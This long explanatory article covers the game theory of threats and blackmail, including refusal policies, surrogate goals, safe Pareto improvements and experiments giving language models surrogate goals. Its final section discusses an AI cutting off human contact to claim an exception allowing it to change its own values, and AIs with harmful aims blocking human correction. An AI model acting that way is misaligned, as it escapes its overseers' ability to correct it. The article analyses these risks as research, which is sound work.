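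The test is most useful when the successor has hostile goals of its own. Suppose a builder creates a successor that wants to burn down the target's factory but will settle for money instead. The successor would enjoy burning the factory, so by Schelling's definition it is only giving a warning. But the builder never wanted the factory to burn, and gave the successor that desire in order to get the money. Samin would count this as a threat, because someone created the preference in order to influence the target. A target that looked only at what the successor wants would treat it as a warning and pay.

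The mortgage lender is a harder case. One commenter warned that people who ignore threats will have a bad time if they also ignore "threats" such as "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house". Taken literally, the test wrongly implies that borrowers should ignore this warning, because the lender would not have lent if it had expected them never to pay.

The lender differs from the successor in two ways. First, it repossesses the house to get its money back, and would do so even if this never persuaded anyone to pay. Samin says the same of a landlord, who evicts a tenant to rent to someone else. Second, the borrower would be worse off without the lender, with no loan and no house. The target should therefore apply the test to the harmful act instead of the agent as a whole. It should refuse if both nobody would have arranged the harm except to influence targets, and the target would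 have been better off if nobody had tried.

### A prisoner's dilemma with a third option

Yudkowsky's case for refusing uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which either player can also ruin both. Armstrong described it in 2010 in another story about the Baron and the Countess, and credited the example to Yudkowsky. The two play an ordinary round of the dilemma, and then each picks up a nuclear bomb. The first number in each cell is the Baron's payoff.

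| | Countess cooperates | Countess defects | Countess sets off her bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baron cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −∞, −∞ |
| **Baron defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −∞, −∞ |
| **Baron sets off his bomb** | −∞, −∞ | −∞, −∞ | −∞, −∞ |

The Baron chooses a reply to each move the Countess might make, and she treats his choice as fixed. In the ordinary round, the most he can force is mutual cooperation, because she can always protect herself by defecting.

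The bombs remove that protection, because the Baron now commits to defecting if the Countess cooperates and to setting off his bomb if she does anything else. She cooperates, since 0 is better than annihilation, and he gets 5. As Armstrong summarizes it, the blackmailer could force cooperation before and can now force the outcome he likes best.

*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Yudkowsky's argument that a rational agent would not let this happen. In his version, the third option costs each player 100. If the Baron faces a rock with "defect" written on it, no threat will change what the rock does. He gets 1 by defecting and loses 100 by setting off his bomb, so he has no reason to make a threat. The rock gets 1, whereas the Countess got 0.

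Yudkowsky concludes that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, since behaving like one is simple and takes few resources. The Countess was vulnerable only because the Baron could predict that she would respond to his threat. But a rock also misses out on deals, so it never gets the payoff of 3 from mutual cooperation. Yudkowsky therefore thinks an agent should respond to offers that benefit both sides but not to threats.

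Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, had already designed programs with something like this combination for the ordinary game in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Like DupocBot, the programs can cooperate with programs that differ from themselves, but they never cooperate with an opponent that defects. An agent that kept to that rule when the bombs were available could not give in to the Baron, because giving in means cooperating while he defects. However, the paper did not study the game with bombs, and the Baron could still set his off against such an agent.

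### Destroying rocks to impress everyone else

Yudkowsky made an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions. The LessWrong post argues that a threatener might have good reason to do this. If rocks escape punishment, every victim will want to become one. Destroying the occasional rock shows the other victims that becoming one won't protect them, and this may be worth the loss to the threatener if they keep surrendering.

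How often he can do this without losing overall depends on how many rocks he meets. With Yudkowsky's payoffs, suppose that the Baron deals with many Countesses and that all except the rocks will give in. He gets 5 from each Countess who gives in to blackmail, compared with 3 from cooperating. But he loses 100 on each rock he destroys, when he could have gained 1 by defecting. Blackmail therefore leaves him 2 better off for each Countess who gives in and 101 worse off for each rock, so he needs at least 51 compliant targets for every rock. If he lost only 5 from the bomb instead of 100, he would need more than three. With Armstrong's infinite losses, no number would be enough.

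The policy can therefore succeed or fail depending on how many targets give in when it begins. If almost everyone gives in, the Baron rarely has to destroy anything, and a target that expects destruction if it refuses will choose 0 over −100. If more than about 2 percent of his targets are already rocks and will stay that way, he loses more from the policy than he gains.

Reputation affects both sides. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that carrying out a threat makes the threatener's later threats more credible, while backing down makes them less so. A member of the mafia might also gain respect by following through. The essay still says the effect on a threatener's reputation is probably bad in most cases, though this is far from clear. For the target, the main effect of giving in, according to the essay, is that others will try extortion too. A successful bargain doesn't have this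 drawback, because it gives nobody a reason to harm the target.

The post's threatener fails the test of origin. He destroys rocks only because other targets surrender, and he would have no reason to if none did. But a target that refuses alone can't remove that reason. It loses 100, and the threatener keeps exploiting the rest.

A similar disagreement arose over criminal punishment. Samin had written that a punishment meant only to deter would not work on smarter people. One reader objected that the state would still have an interest in punishing them as an example to others. Samin replied that a society of mostly smart people would overthrow a government that treated them unfairly. This answer requires many people to refuse together, so someone who faces the state alone would be unwise to rely on it.

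### Commitments to ignore commitments

A threatener who knows that targets refuse threats can try to commit to ignoring their refusal. One forum writer illustrated this with a newly elected mayor who has many dark secrets. On live video, a hypnotist implants in the mayor an unbreakable suggestion never to give in to blackmail. Blackmailers see the video and give up, and soon every new mayor does the same.

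Then, on election night, a local crime boss sends the next mayor a video before the mayor's usual session with the hypnotist. The video shows a hypnotist hypnotizing the boss to blackmail the new mayor even if the mayor can no longer give in. The payoff table for this situation lists the boss's payoff first in each cell.

| | Mayor gives in | Mayor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Boss blackmails** | 20, −10 | −1, −100 |
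| **Boss does nothing** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The boss can no longer choose the bottom row, so the mayor should give in. Visiting the hypnotist would only guarantee the loss of 100. The mayor could have committed earlier to ignoring any commitment the boss made, but the boss could then have committed to ignoring the mayor's commitment, and so on. Agents that can act as though they had committed earlier don't escape this regress, because both sides can do it. One reader suggested that future mayors should resolve never to open a video from a crime boss, which is Schelling's advice to make oneself unreachable.

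The test of origin seems to cover every commitment the boss might make, so the mayor doesn't need a new policy for each. The boss went to the hypnotist only because he thought that mayors would yield to a hypnotised boss. He wouldn't have gone if he had expected them to refuse even then, and the same is true of any further commitment.

But the boss can apply the same test to the mayor. The mayor adopted a policy of refusal only to discourage blackmailers. If mayors had expected blackmailers to ignore the policy, they would have had no reason to adopt it, so the boss may conclude that he should ignore it. Each side can therefore dismiss the other's commitment as an attempt to influence its own behavior.

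Another reader showed this symmetry by rewriting the story as two programs that each output 0 or 1. If the boss's program blackmails only when it predicts success, the mayor's program can deter it by refusing. If the boss's program always blackmails, a mayor's program that adapts will give in. If both programs are rigid, the boss blackmails and the mayor refuses. If each program runs the other before deciding, neither finishes. The logic doesn't identify which program belongs to the blackmailer, so any general proof that targets can protect themselves would also prove that blackmailers can defeat that protection.

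The reader guessed that two superintelligences would recognise this and settle on some compromise. If only one of them could blackmail the other, it might make half the threats available to it, and the other would give in every time. The reader disliked this conclusion but could not see how to avoid it.

Some factor outside the logic would have to favour one side. A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk suggested under Samin's post that targets might cooperate against threateners, but thought that other factors could favour the threateners. The commenter was not convinced that the factors favouring targets were strong enough to make the problem safe to ignore.

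Whether refusing is better can also depend on the payoffs. Suppose that every boss will blackmail a mayor who gives in, and that some will blackmail one who refuses. A mayor who gives in loses 10 per boss, while one who refuses loses 100 for each boss who goes ahead, so refusing is better as long as fewer than one boss in ten would go ahead. Giving in only some of the time would hardly help. A boss loses so little from a failed attempt that the mayor would have to give in less than once in 21 times to make blackmail unprofitable.

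### When the target cannot tell who built the agent

A builder that expects targets to check where a successor came from will try to hide the successor's origin. In the $10 split, the builder might claim that its negotiating program is old, that nobody knows how to change it, and that it has always asked for $9. Samin's landlord example depends on the tenant being sure that the landlord did not alter its own preferences to look like someone who would evict.

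If the target can't tell real accidents from disguised successors, it needs one policy for both. Suppose some fixed demands for $9 are accidents, and the rest come from builders who would settle for $5 if they expected a refusal. A target that always accepts gets $1 every time. One that always refuses gets nothing from the accidents and $5 from the builders, so it does better on average as long as fewer than four in five of the demands are accidents.

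The same calculation favours giving way to a boulder. Suppose that the driver loses 1 unit of utility by swerving and 100 by crashing. A driver who always swerves loses 1 each time, even if people roll boulders on purpose. A driver who never swerves loses 100 whenever the boulder is natural, so never swerving is the better policy only if fewer than one boulder in a hundred is natural. Drivers are therefore right to swerve, but this means that a builder gains most by disguising its agent as a natural disaster that the target can easily avoid and would be badly harmed by ignoring.

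Samin proposed randomising the response in uncertain cases. If some agents could turn themselves into animals, a driver who could not tell them from real animals might sometimes tranquillise one that charged. Doing so often enough would make the disguise unprofitable. The method requires a tolerable way to stop the attack, which a target facing a ruinous threat may not have.

Even a target that knows whom it faces may not know what they would do if it refused. In one discussion of Yudkowsky's views, bandits tell farmers to hand over half their wheat or die. If the bandits would happily kill the farmers and take everything, their demand isn't a threat in Yudkowsky's sense, and the farmers might do well to hand over the wheat. A commenter objected that this gives even bluffing bandits a reason to act like killers. The farmers must then judge whether to believe them, which is much harder than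 following a rule against giving in to threats.

A builder could also avoid creating hostile goals by finding someone who already has them. In the plot from *24*, the president's opponent wanted to ruin him long before the ex-wife sold the evidence. Nobody had installed the opponent's motives, so a target that checked only those would miss her role. It would have to ask why the opponent now has the evidence. If the ex-wife had handed it over to put pressure on the president, he should treat the demand as hers. But she sold it for money, and the opponent would gain by releasing it anyway, so refusing would give neither of them much reason to stop.

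### Threateners that nobody designed

In another online discussion, a writer cited the slogan "don't negotiate with terrorists" to justify continuing to publish work that had provoked some readers into harassing food critics. A commenter replied that the slogan did not apply because the readers weren't harassing critics to make the writer stop, so stopping would not encourage anyone else to become a harasser. More generally, the commenter thought it is fine to give in to an opponent who isn't acting strategically, provided that nobody made the opponent that way in order to gain from it.

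The writer accepted most of this but wanted to count evolution, including cultural evolution, as something that can make an opponent unstrategic for gain. There is a case for this, since anger and a taste for revenge may have evolved partly because they made other people give way. Still, the writer agreed that someone who shouts in a canyon and causes a landslide can't defend the shout as a refusal to give in to "rock terrorism".

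Whether refusal makes sense depends on what influenced the process that produced the threatener. A bull may charge because its ancestors drove off rivals that way, but no policy a hiker adopts today could have affected those ancestors, so the hiker should run. A custom of bullying among people, by contrast, can spread when victims give in and die out when they don't, so refusal could weaken it even if nobody planned it.

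The same applies to an AI that becomes committed to a demand by accident. Suppose a company trains a negotiating system by rewarding it for the money it brings in, and the system learns to insist on $9 because most of its practice partners gave in. It would not have learned this if those partners had refused, and the company may train the next version on the results of real negotiations. A target that deals with many such systems therefore has good reason to refuse, even though refusing will not change the demand of the one it faces.

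### What refusal costs when the threat is real

Refusing does not protect a target from a threatener who carries out the threat anyway. One critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory describes how an agent could exploit this by changing its own values so that it enjoys making followers of the theory look stupid. The agent could then blackmail them without risk, because it would benefit whether they paid or refused.

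This is the same case as the successor with installed goals, and under the test, the target should still refuse if the agent changed its values to get the payments. But if the agent would now be just as happy with a refusal, refusing gains the target nothing in this encounter. Refusing can benefit the target only if other agents decide not to make the same change because they expect refusals. The prospect of refusal would not have deterred an agent that changed its values for some other reason.

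In Yudkowsky's fiction, the people of a society called dath ilan would let aliens destroy the universe rather than pay them $5 not to. A reader found this hard to accept, since people in power make worse threats all the time and humanity would not survive if everyone always refused. On rereading, the reader decided that individuals can't realistically avoid giving in, but that institutions can adopt refusal as a public position, as governments do when they say they won't negotiate with terrorists.

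Kokotajlo gave kidnapping as an example of how this can work. Most people would probably pay to free someone they love, but few have to, because governments suppress kidnapping. Individuals don't need to be good at refusing threats if someone else makes threats unprofitable. Dai doubted that the comparison would hold for superintelligent AIs. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and working and guard against revolt. An AI could instead demand that its victims build another AI with its own goals and let it take over.

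Some AIs may have little reason to fear a damaging conflict. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* notes that evolution tends to produce a preference for fairness, but warns that AIs could have values very different from ours. A commenter who debated the question with Kokotajlo thought that an agent would commit to harming anyone who refused it only if it had extreme values and little to lose. The commenter added that nobody knows what badly trained AIs might prefer.

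### Building a detector for exploitation

Kokotajlo has suggested a way to give an AI this kind of resistance without first working out a complete theory of rational choice. The AI would choose actions by their expected consequences, but a classifier trained to judge whether a situation counts as exploitation would check each plan it considered. The AI would reject any plan that scored too high for exploitation. Alternatively, the designers could make the AI treat being exploited as an enormous loss.

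How well this works depends on the classifier. An opponent might look for a demand that should count as exploitation but that the classifier fails to flag, much as the Baron could present blackmail as a firm price. A powerful opponent might run a copy of the AI and try millions of demands until one worked. Kokotajlo answers that the classifier could count any demand found this way as exploitation, whatever it looked like. The AI would then be vulnerable only to opponents it didn't know were copying it.

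If the classifier flags too many honest demands as threats, the AI will turn down good deals. Suppose that one firm demand in 20 is a threat, and that the classifier catches 90 percent of threats but flags 10 percent of honest demands. Out of 1,000 demands, the AI would refuse 45 threats and 95 honest demands, so about two-thirds of its refusals would be mistakes. Parfit's threat-ignorer didn't have this problem, because she faced only one other person and knew what he was doing.

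Kokotajlo would also let the AI revise its idea of exploitation as it reasoned about ethics, much as judges reinterpret a constitution. The current classifier would check that reasoning too, so that an opponent could not talk the AI into a definition with a gap the opponent could use. The AI could also put off thinking about what particular opponents might threaten until it had settled on a good general policy.

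The commenter debating Kokotajlo objected that some opponents won't adapt to such a constraint and will carry out their threats anyway. Kokotajlo agreed that the AI could still suffer badly, but said it would not be exploited, because exploitation means that the other side benefits. The commenter accepted this but thought it was true almost by definition. Kokotajlo conceded that if enough opponents had already committed themselves, every way of resisting exploitation might do more harm than good.

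### Refusal as a threat

A detector also needs a definition of a threat. The usual definition in game theory covers any announced response that would harm both sides. By that standard, a responder in the ultimatum game who insists on half is making a threat, like the Baron with his minimum price. A target that accepts unfair demands only some of the time is also making one, since each refusal costs both sides money. Even "I will ignore all threats" is a threat if ignoring one leads to a disaster for both sides.

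One reader proposed asking whether an action makes sense even if the other side never changes its behaviour. A society that exiles killers gains by being rid of them, whether or not exile deters anyone else. A government that crucifies people for not paying taxes uses up resources and gains nothing unless others pay out of fear. This test agrees with the test of origin, but it also counts the ultimatum-game responder as a threatener, because rejecting $4 makes sense only as a way to get better offers.

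To excuse the responder, one has to add that half is a fair share. Another reader suggested that a demand is not a threat if both sides can still get what well-coordinated rational players would get on average. The responder's demand for half meets this condition, unlike the builder's demand for $9. The condition also distinguishes the mayor from the crime boss, since the mayor wants only to be left alone. But it brings back the problem of Kokotajlo's two AIs, which went to war because they had different standards of fairness.

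Nobody has derived these recommendations, or the probabilistic rule, from a formal decision theory. Kokotajlo suspects that no simple procedure would do well among many different agents that can learn about each other and commit themselves in advance. He thinks nine out of ten people might outperform the best simple procedure. He suggests instead imagining how a wise and virtuous person would decide if they were free of their remaining faults and had time, powerful tools and perhaps copies of themselves to consult, and then looking for weaknesses in that way of deciding.

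Dai was less impressed by human judgement. He argued that many people change their lives because of empty threats of hell, film heroes regularly give in to villains, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. He thought AIs that learn from people or defer to them might be no better, and that future threats may be unlike any people have faced. Kokotajlo replied that AIs that learn from people could still surpass them. He agreed about AIs that defer to people, and said that scenario accounts for a good part of the risk he sees of really nasty conflict.

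## Successors with surrogate goals as a defence

A policy of refusal discourages threats but does not reduce the harm from those that are made anyway. Another defence tries to make those threats harmless. The target, like the builder, replaces itself with a successor. This successor has an extra goal that the target does not care about, and threateners can aim at that goal instead of at anything the target values.

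Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016. Tobias Baumann introduced the name "surrogate goal" in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017).

### The platinum sphere

In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, and Bob may threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She gives herself a new and pointless goal of preventing anyone from ever making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If Alice refuses to pay and he carries out this threat, the sphere gets made but she stays alive.

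People can't easily change what they care about, though Baumann suggests that anger at the burning of flags or holy books may be similar to a surrogate goal. A target that builds an AI successor could give it such a goal from the start.

In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a threatener has a button that would destroy the target's $10,000. Pressing it would cost the threatener $500, and the threatener demands $1,000 for not pressing it. Suppose the target's successor dreads the sphere exactly as much as losing the $10,000, and that making the sphere would also cost the threatener $500.

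| | Threatener's gain | Target's real gain | How bad the successor thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Successor pays** | $1,000 | −$1,000 | like losing $1,000 |
| **Successor refuses, threatener destroys the money** | −$500 | −$10,000 | like losing $10,000 |
| **Successor refuses, threatener makes the sphere** | −$500 | $0 | like losing $10,000 |

Suppose also that the successor pays four times in five, whichever threat it faces, and that the threatener always follows through after a refusal. The threatener then gains $700 on average with either threat. The target loses $2,800 on average when the threats are against its money, but only $800 when they are about spheres.

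The remaining $800 is what the target concedes, and the surrogate goal does not reduce it. The successor has to pay this often to prevent something harmless because, if it paid only seven times in ten to prevent a sphere, the threatener would average $550 from threatening spheres and $700 from threatening the money, and would go back to threatening the money.

### Getting the threatener to switch

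With equal payoffs, the threatener has no reason to threaten spheres rather than money. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the successor care slightly more about the new goal. If the successor paid 81 percent of the time to prevent a sphere, the threatener would average $715 by switching to spheres, and the target would lose $810. The target could instead make its successor less willing to pay when someone threatens the money. But a threatener who hadn't heard of the surrogate goal, or ignored it, would face more refusals and do more real damage.

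A threatener seeking maximum pressure might threaten the surrogate goal and the original goal at once. Baumann suggests making the successor fear larger spheres more, so that a threatener can always increase the pressure by threatening to create a larger one. The two goals must also be separate. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murders, Bob could target both goals with a single death threat.

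The surrogate threat must also cost the threatener the same to carry out as the original. A solid platinum sphere of the size Baumann describes would weigh about 880 kilograms and cost tens of millions of dollars, so a threatener with a $500 button would not make one. If the surrogate threat is too cheap, the target pays more. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) applies the Nash bargaining solution to this case. If the threat is fully credible, the target pays half the difference between the harm it fears and the threatener's cost, which is $4,750 with the figures above. If making the sphere cost only $300, the payment would rise to $4,850.

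The target will rarely know the threatener's costs so exactly. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that neither side usually knows how attractive each threat is to the other. A target that wants to be sure of deflecting threats must make the surrogate goal more attractive to attack, which weakens its bargaining position.

The threatener must also believe that the goal is real. If Alice only pretends to dread spheres and Bob realises this, he will threaten her life. He will do the same if her dread is real but he doubts it, which leaves her no worse off than before. Once she has changed, though, she has a reason to hide it, because anyone who learns about the sphere can use it against her. Baumann therefore advises announcing the change before making it. An AI successor might let threateners inspect it, but trained networks are hard to interpret, which makes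 any successor hard to verify.

The surrogate goal must also last. Yudkowsky, who thought of a similar scheme independently, objected that the successor would want to protect itself from threats about spheres, and could do so by deleting the goal or adding another surrogate goal on top. Baumann suggests making the successor care about keeping its goals, though this could also prevent useful changes. Yudkowsky would base the surrogate goal on an event that sometimes happens without a threat. If spheres appear only when somebody makes a threat, the successor's simplest protection is to stop caring about them. If they also appear naturally, a successor that stopped caring would no longer prevent those spheres, which would be a loss by its present standards.

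If a surrogate goal is to prevent something that also happens naturally, the successor will spend resources preventing the natural cases too. Baumann's original choice avoids this, since platinum spheres of one exact size almost never occur naturally. The goal could instead apply only to spheres that people make as threats, but the successor would then need a reliable way to recognise a threat.

A surrogate goal may not deflect threats when other people share the original goal. Alice's relatives care whether she lives but not whether someone makes her sphere, so Bob may still prefer to threaten her life if he hopes to extract money from the whole family. The relatives could adopt the same surrogate goal, but they would have to agree on it, and each might prefer a rarer one that fewer people threaten.

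### Experiments with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can take a harmless threat as seriously as a harmful one. The surrogate goal was to stop people from burning money. With GPT-4's help, the researchers wrote 101 scenarios, each with two versions of a threat. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spend money spreading damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount. A model with the surrogate goal should give in equally often to both threats.

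The simplest of the four methods was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one. The second fine-tuned the model on examples of the desired responses. The third split the task into three steps, each in a separate conversation. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary threat, and then responded to the rewritten version. The fourth added special training for the rewriting step.

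Because the conversations are separate, the model has no information that the real threat is harmless when it decides whether to give in. With that information, it might be less likely to give in, and threateners would then have no reason to switch.

Fine-tuning made the responses to the two kinds of threat most similar. The three-step method did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers also tested the models on 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The surrogate goal should have had no effect in these situations.

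| Method | Typical change in how often the model acted to save the money |
|---|---|
| **Three steps** | at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| **Simple prompt, with written reasoning** | just over 5 points |
| **Fine-tuning** | about 9 points |
| **Simple prompt, without written reasoning** | over 10 points |

The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus much worse at standard tests of ability, mainly because the model refused more questions, but had no such effect on GPT-4. The three-step method hardly affected the scores, but its weakness is that a model may refuse to write out a threat. GPT-3.5 refused so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers.

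Oesterheld and colleagues had to change how the models normally responded to threats before they could begin the experiment. Some models seemed never to give in. Even strong models often gave in as readily to a pointless threat, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas, as to a harmful one. The models are now several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently.

The experiments also did not include a threatener who could choose between the two threats, so they show that a model can treat both alike but not that threateners would switch. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer negative advertisements with positive ones. It is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

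### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal makes a failed negotiation less harmful, but the successor still bargains as though it were just as harmful as before. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), by Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, develops this idea into a general theory. A Pareto improvement is a change that helps someone and harms nobody. A safe Pareto improvement, or SPI, is a change to how parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. It is "safe" because nobody has to predict how the bargaining would otherwise have gone.

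In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Demand Game, both sides adopt something like a surrogate goal at the same time. In one illustrative version, two countries send delegates to settle a dispute over territory. Each delegate can demand the territory or hold back, and can bring either a full army or a small force.

| | Both bring full armies | Both bring small forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
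| **Only the first demands** | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| **Only the second demands** | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **Both demand** | −10, −10 | −2, −2 |

A small force that meets a full army loses everything, so suppose its side gets −12 and the other side gets 6. Each delegate then does better with a full army, whatever the other brings, so both bring full armies. The countries may have no idea whether their delegates will clash.

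They can still do better by binding both delegates to bring small forces and to bargain as if each side would lose 10 in a clash. The delegates then face the same payoffs as before and should make the same decisions. If they would have reached a settlement, they reach the same one. If they would have gone to war, each country loses 2 instead of 10.

The argument needs two assumptions about the delegates. First, they must never choose an option when another is better whatever the opponent does, which is why the countries could predict that both delegates would send full armies. Second, they must play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. The orders must also bind both delegates, since either country would gain by secretly sending a full army against a small force.

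### Bargaining with tokens

It may be hard to check that a delegate is acting on payoffs its country does not share. Sauerberg and Oesterheld, in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2026), studied SPIs that rely instead on promises whose breach others can detect by watching the game. In one method, the parties first play a "token game", for example by each writing a move on paper and revealing it at the same time. The tokens mean nothing by themselves, but the parties have bound themselves to act on the result in the real game.

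Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) adds payments between the players. In one example, two players are in a game of Chicken, but the second can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. The second player would never normally concede, because swerving always gives it a higher payoff, but the token game makes use of this option.

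| Tokens | Payoffs without the token game | Payoffs with it | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both swerve |
| **Only the first dares** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | The second concedes and the first pays it 3 |
| **Only the second dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | The second concedes and the first pays it 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | The second concedes and the first pays it 4 |

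A player who expects to win 5 by daring would not agree to share the 8 equally every time, because an equal share is only 4. With the tokens, that player still gets 5, and the loser gets 3 instead of 1.

The players keep some risk of a crash because both would dare if daring were safe. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, which preserves the balance between the options. In the symmetric equilibrium of both the original game and the token game, each player dares one time in six. Their average payoff rises from about 2.7 to about 3.8.

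The players may need to destroy some of their own winnings to preserve this balance. Sometimes the only way to improve an outcome for one player also gives the other so much that it would change what the other wants to do. The other player can prevent this by promising to destroy the excess.

They might also sell an outsider a contract that pays according to the tokens. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that with such contracts, SPIs exist in almost every game except those in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. In tests on randomly generated games, their new methods found SPIs more often than earlier ones and produced larger gains, and payments between the players helped most.

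### Renegotiation programs

The parties might prefer to keep their bargaining unchanged until it fails. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that can read each other's code, as Tennenholtz's could, and try to renegotiate when their demands clash.

Each program contains an ordinary bargaining program, called its default. A program follows its default if the opponent's program cannot renegotiate. If both can renegotiate, each works out what would happen if both followed their defaults. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same better outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

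With such programs, the two AIs in the dispute over a joint successor's values could keep their original demands and fall back on a struggle for control without a doomsday device. They could go further and simulate the war, or hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as a real war would. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

The two sides might still disagree about the fallback, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program list a range of outcomes it would accept, and the programs choose from the overlap. They illustrate this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one assistant's employer and 1 to the other's, the second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get nothing.

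Each assistant can safely list the third slot as a fallback. That slot gives the other employer only 1, which that employer could have got by conceding completely, so listing it does not reward stubbornness. If both assistants list it, each employer gets at least 1.

The general guarantee is that each party gets at least as much as in its least favourite efficient outcome, where an outcome is efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing. This guarantee is much better than a ruinous war, but it does not help in every negotiation. If the parties can split the $10 in any way, each one's least favourite efficient outcome is to get nothing, which is also what they get from deadlock.

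### Why each side would take part

Everyone gains if all parties adopt the same SPI, but one party might worry that its willingness to renegotiate will make others bargain harder. The proof by DiGiovanni and colleagues assumes that nobody expects this kind of punishment. It also assumes that the parties choose their programs independently, can read each other's code exactly, and will allow renegotiation when they expect to lose nothing by it.

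The no-punishment assumption is plausible if opponents lose the fallback when they raise their demands against parties that renegotiate. However, the Center on Long-Term Risk has found that one of the published programs makes its offer too freely, so an opponent has little to lose by being more aggressive. Its researchers think a conditional offer would solve this, but they haven't yet confirmed it. An opponent might also judge others by a crude sign, such as whether they use SPIs at all, and be tougher with those that do.

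Less damaging conflict can also lead the parties that take part to demand more, just as milder penalties made locking in more attractive to the two AIs that might each demand 60 percent. Suppose a clash leaves each AI with 40, the amount it would have got by conceding, instead of nothing. If the other AI holds back, an AI gets 60 by locking in and 50 by holding back. If the other locks in, it gets 40 either way. Both therefore lock in, and each ends up with 40, compared with the 48 each expected without the fallback.

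A company could cause the same problem by hiring more aggressive lawyers once it knew that a breakdown in talks would do little harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two conditions that might prevent this. "Participation independence" means that an AI makes the same demand whether or not its opponent takes part in the SPI. "Foreknowledge independence" means that it makes the demand it would have made had it known from the start that the opponent would not take part. The two AIs in the illustration could meet the first condition by demanding 60 percent from everyone, and still end up with 40. They would fail the second, because they would have demanded 60 less often without the fallback. Researchers have not settled whether the second condition is necessary, but this example is a reason to want it.

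### Why the surrogate goal may have to come first

Surrogate goals are particularly vulnerable to threateners who learn of them in advance. Suppose a company plans to hand its negotiations to an AI with the surrogate goal of preventing the creation of platinum spheres, and first commits the AI never to pay more than $100 to anyone who threatens it. The company can take this hard line because a refusal will only lead to the creation of a sphere, which does the company no harm. A threatener who foresees this will expect smaller payments, and may do better by threatening the company's money before the AI takes over.

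If the AI receives its surrogate goal before it sets the policy, it has as much to fear from a refusal as the company once did, so it should be about as cautious as the company would have been. The company would also have to avoid treating the AI's expected arrival as a reason to take risks in the meantime.

Baumann gives another reason to adopt the surrogate goal early. Threateners may want to punish a target for adopting a policy of refusal, because the policy costs them money. If the target already has a successor with a surrogate goal, the threateners can aim the punishment at that goal too.

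The order also matters for a problem that Oesterheld calls a gap in the justification for surrogate goals. In the $10,000 example, the surrogate goal cuts the target's average loss from $2,800 to $800, but only compared with a successor that already paid four times in five. A target that could convince the threatener it would never pay might lose nothing. An SPI that improves on the parties' usual strategies may still be worse than some strategy they haven't considered.

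One response is for the target to decide first only whether to adopt the surrogate goal, and to leave every other decision to the successor. Whether the successor later pays, refuses or responds at random, the target does better under that policy with the surrogate goal than without it, provided threateners switch to threats involving spheres. This comparison fails if the target has already made other commitments because it expected carried-out threats to be harmless. DiGiovanni and colleagues instead look for an SPI that improves on any program the parties might have chosen.

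### How early rules could shut out the defence

An AI may need a surrogate goal that its developers have forbidden it to adopt. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who prohibit their AI from changing its values without human approval. They have good reason for the rule, because they trained and tested the AI with one set of goals, and if it could replace those goals, the tests would be a poor guide to its later behaviour. An AI with harmful aims could also use this freedom to prevent humans from correcting its new values.

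The rule can still allow the AI to adopt a surrogate goal while people are available to approve it. But if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give permission, the surviving AI could never adopt one. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans, and expects this to add very little risk.

That depends on how well the AI applies the exception. It would have to judge for itself whether a change of values was really a surrogate goal and whether nobody was left to ask. An AI that wanted different values for other reasons could cut off contact and then claim the exception. Even an honest mistake could lead an AI to give a pointless goal as much weight as human lives, with nobody able to correct it.

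Developers could avoid relying on the exception by adding the surrogate goal themselves before they release the AI. Alternatively, they could change how it responds to threats without changing its values. A threat to the surrogate goal is as attractive to a threatener as an ordinary one if the AI is equally likely to give in to both. The three-step method in the language-model experiments does this without retraining the model, so a ban on changing values might not rule it out.

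Early commitments can rule out SPIs too. An AI that has irrevocably ordered a successor to set off a doomsday device after any refusal cannot add a fallback later, even if its opponent would accept one. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) plans to test whether language models endorse such commitments. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk have found informally that current models mostly reason poorly about SPIs, even when given a lot of explanation.
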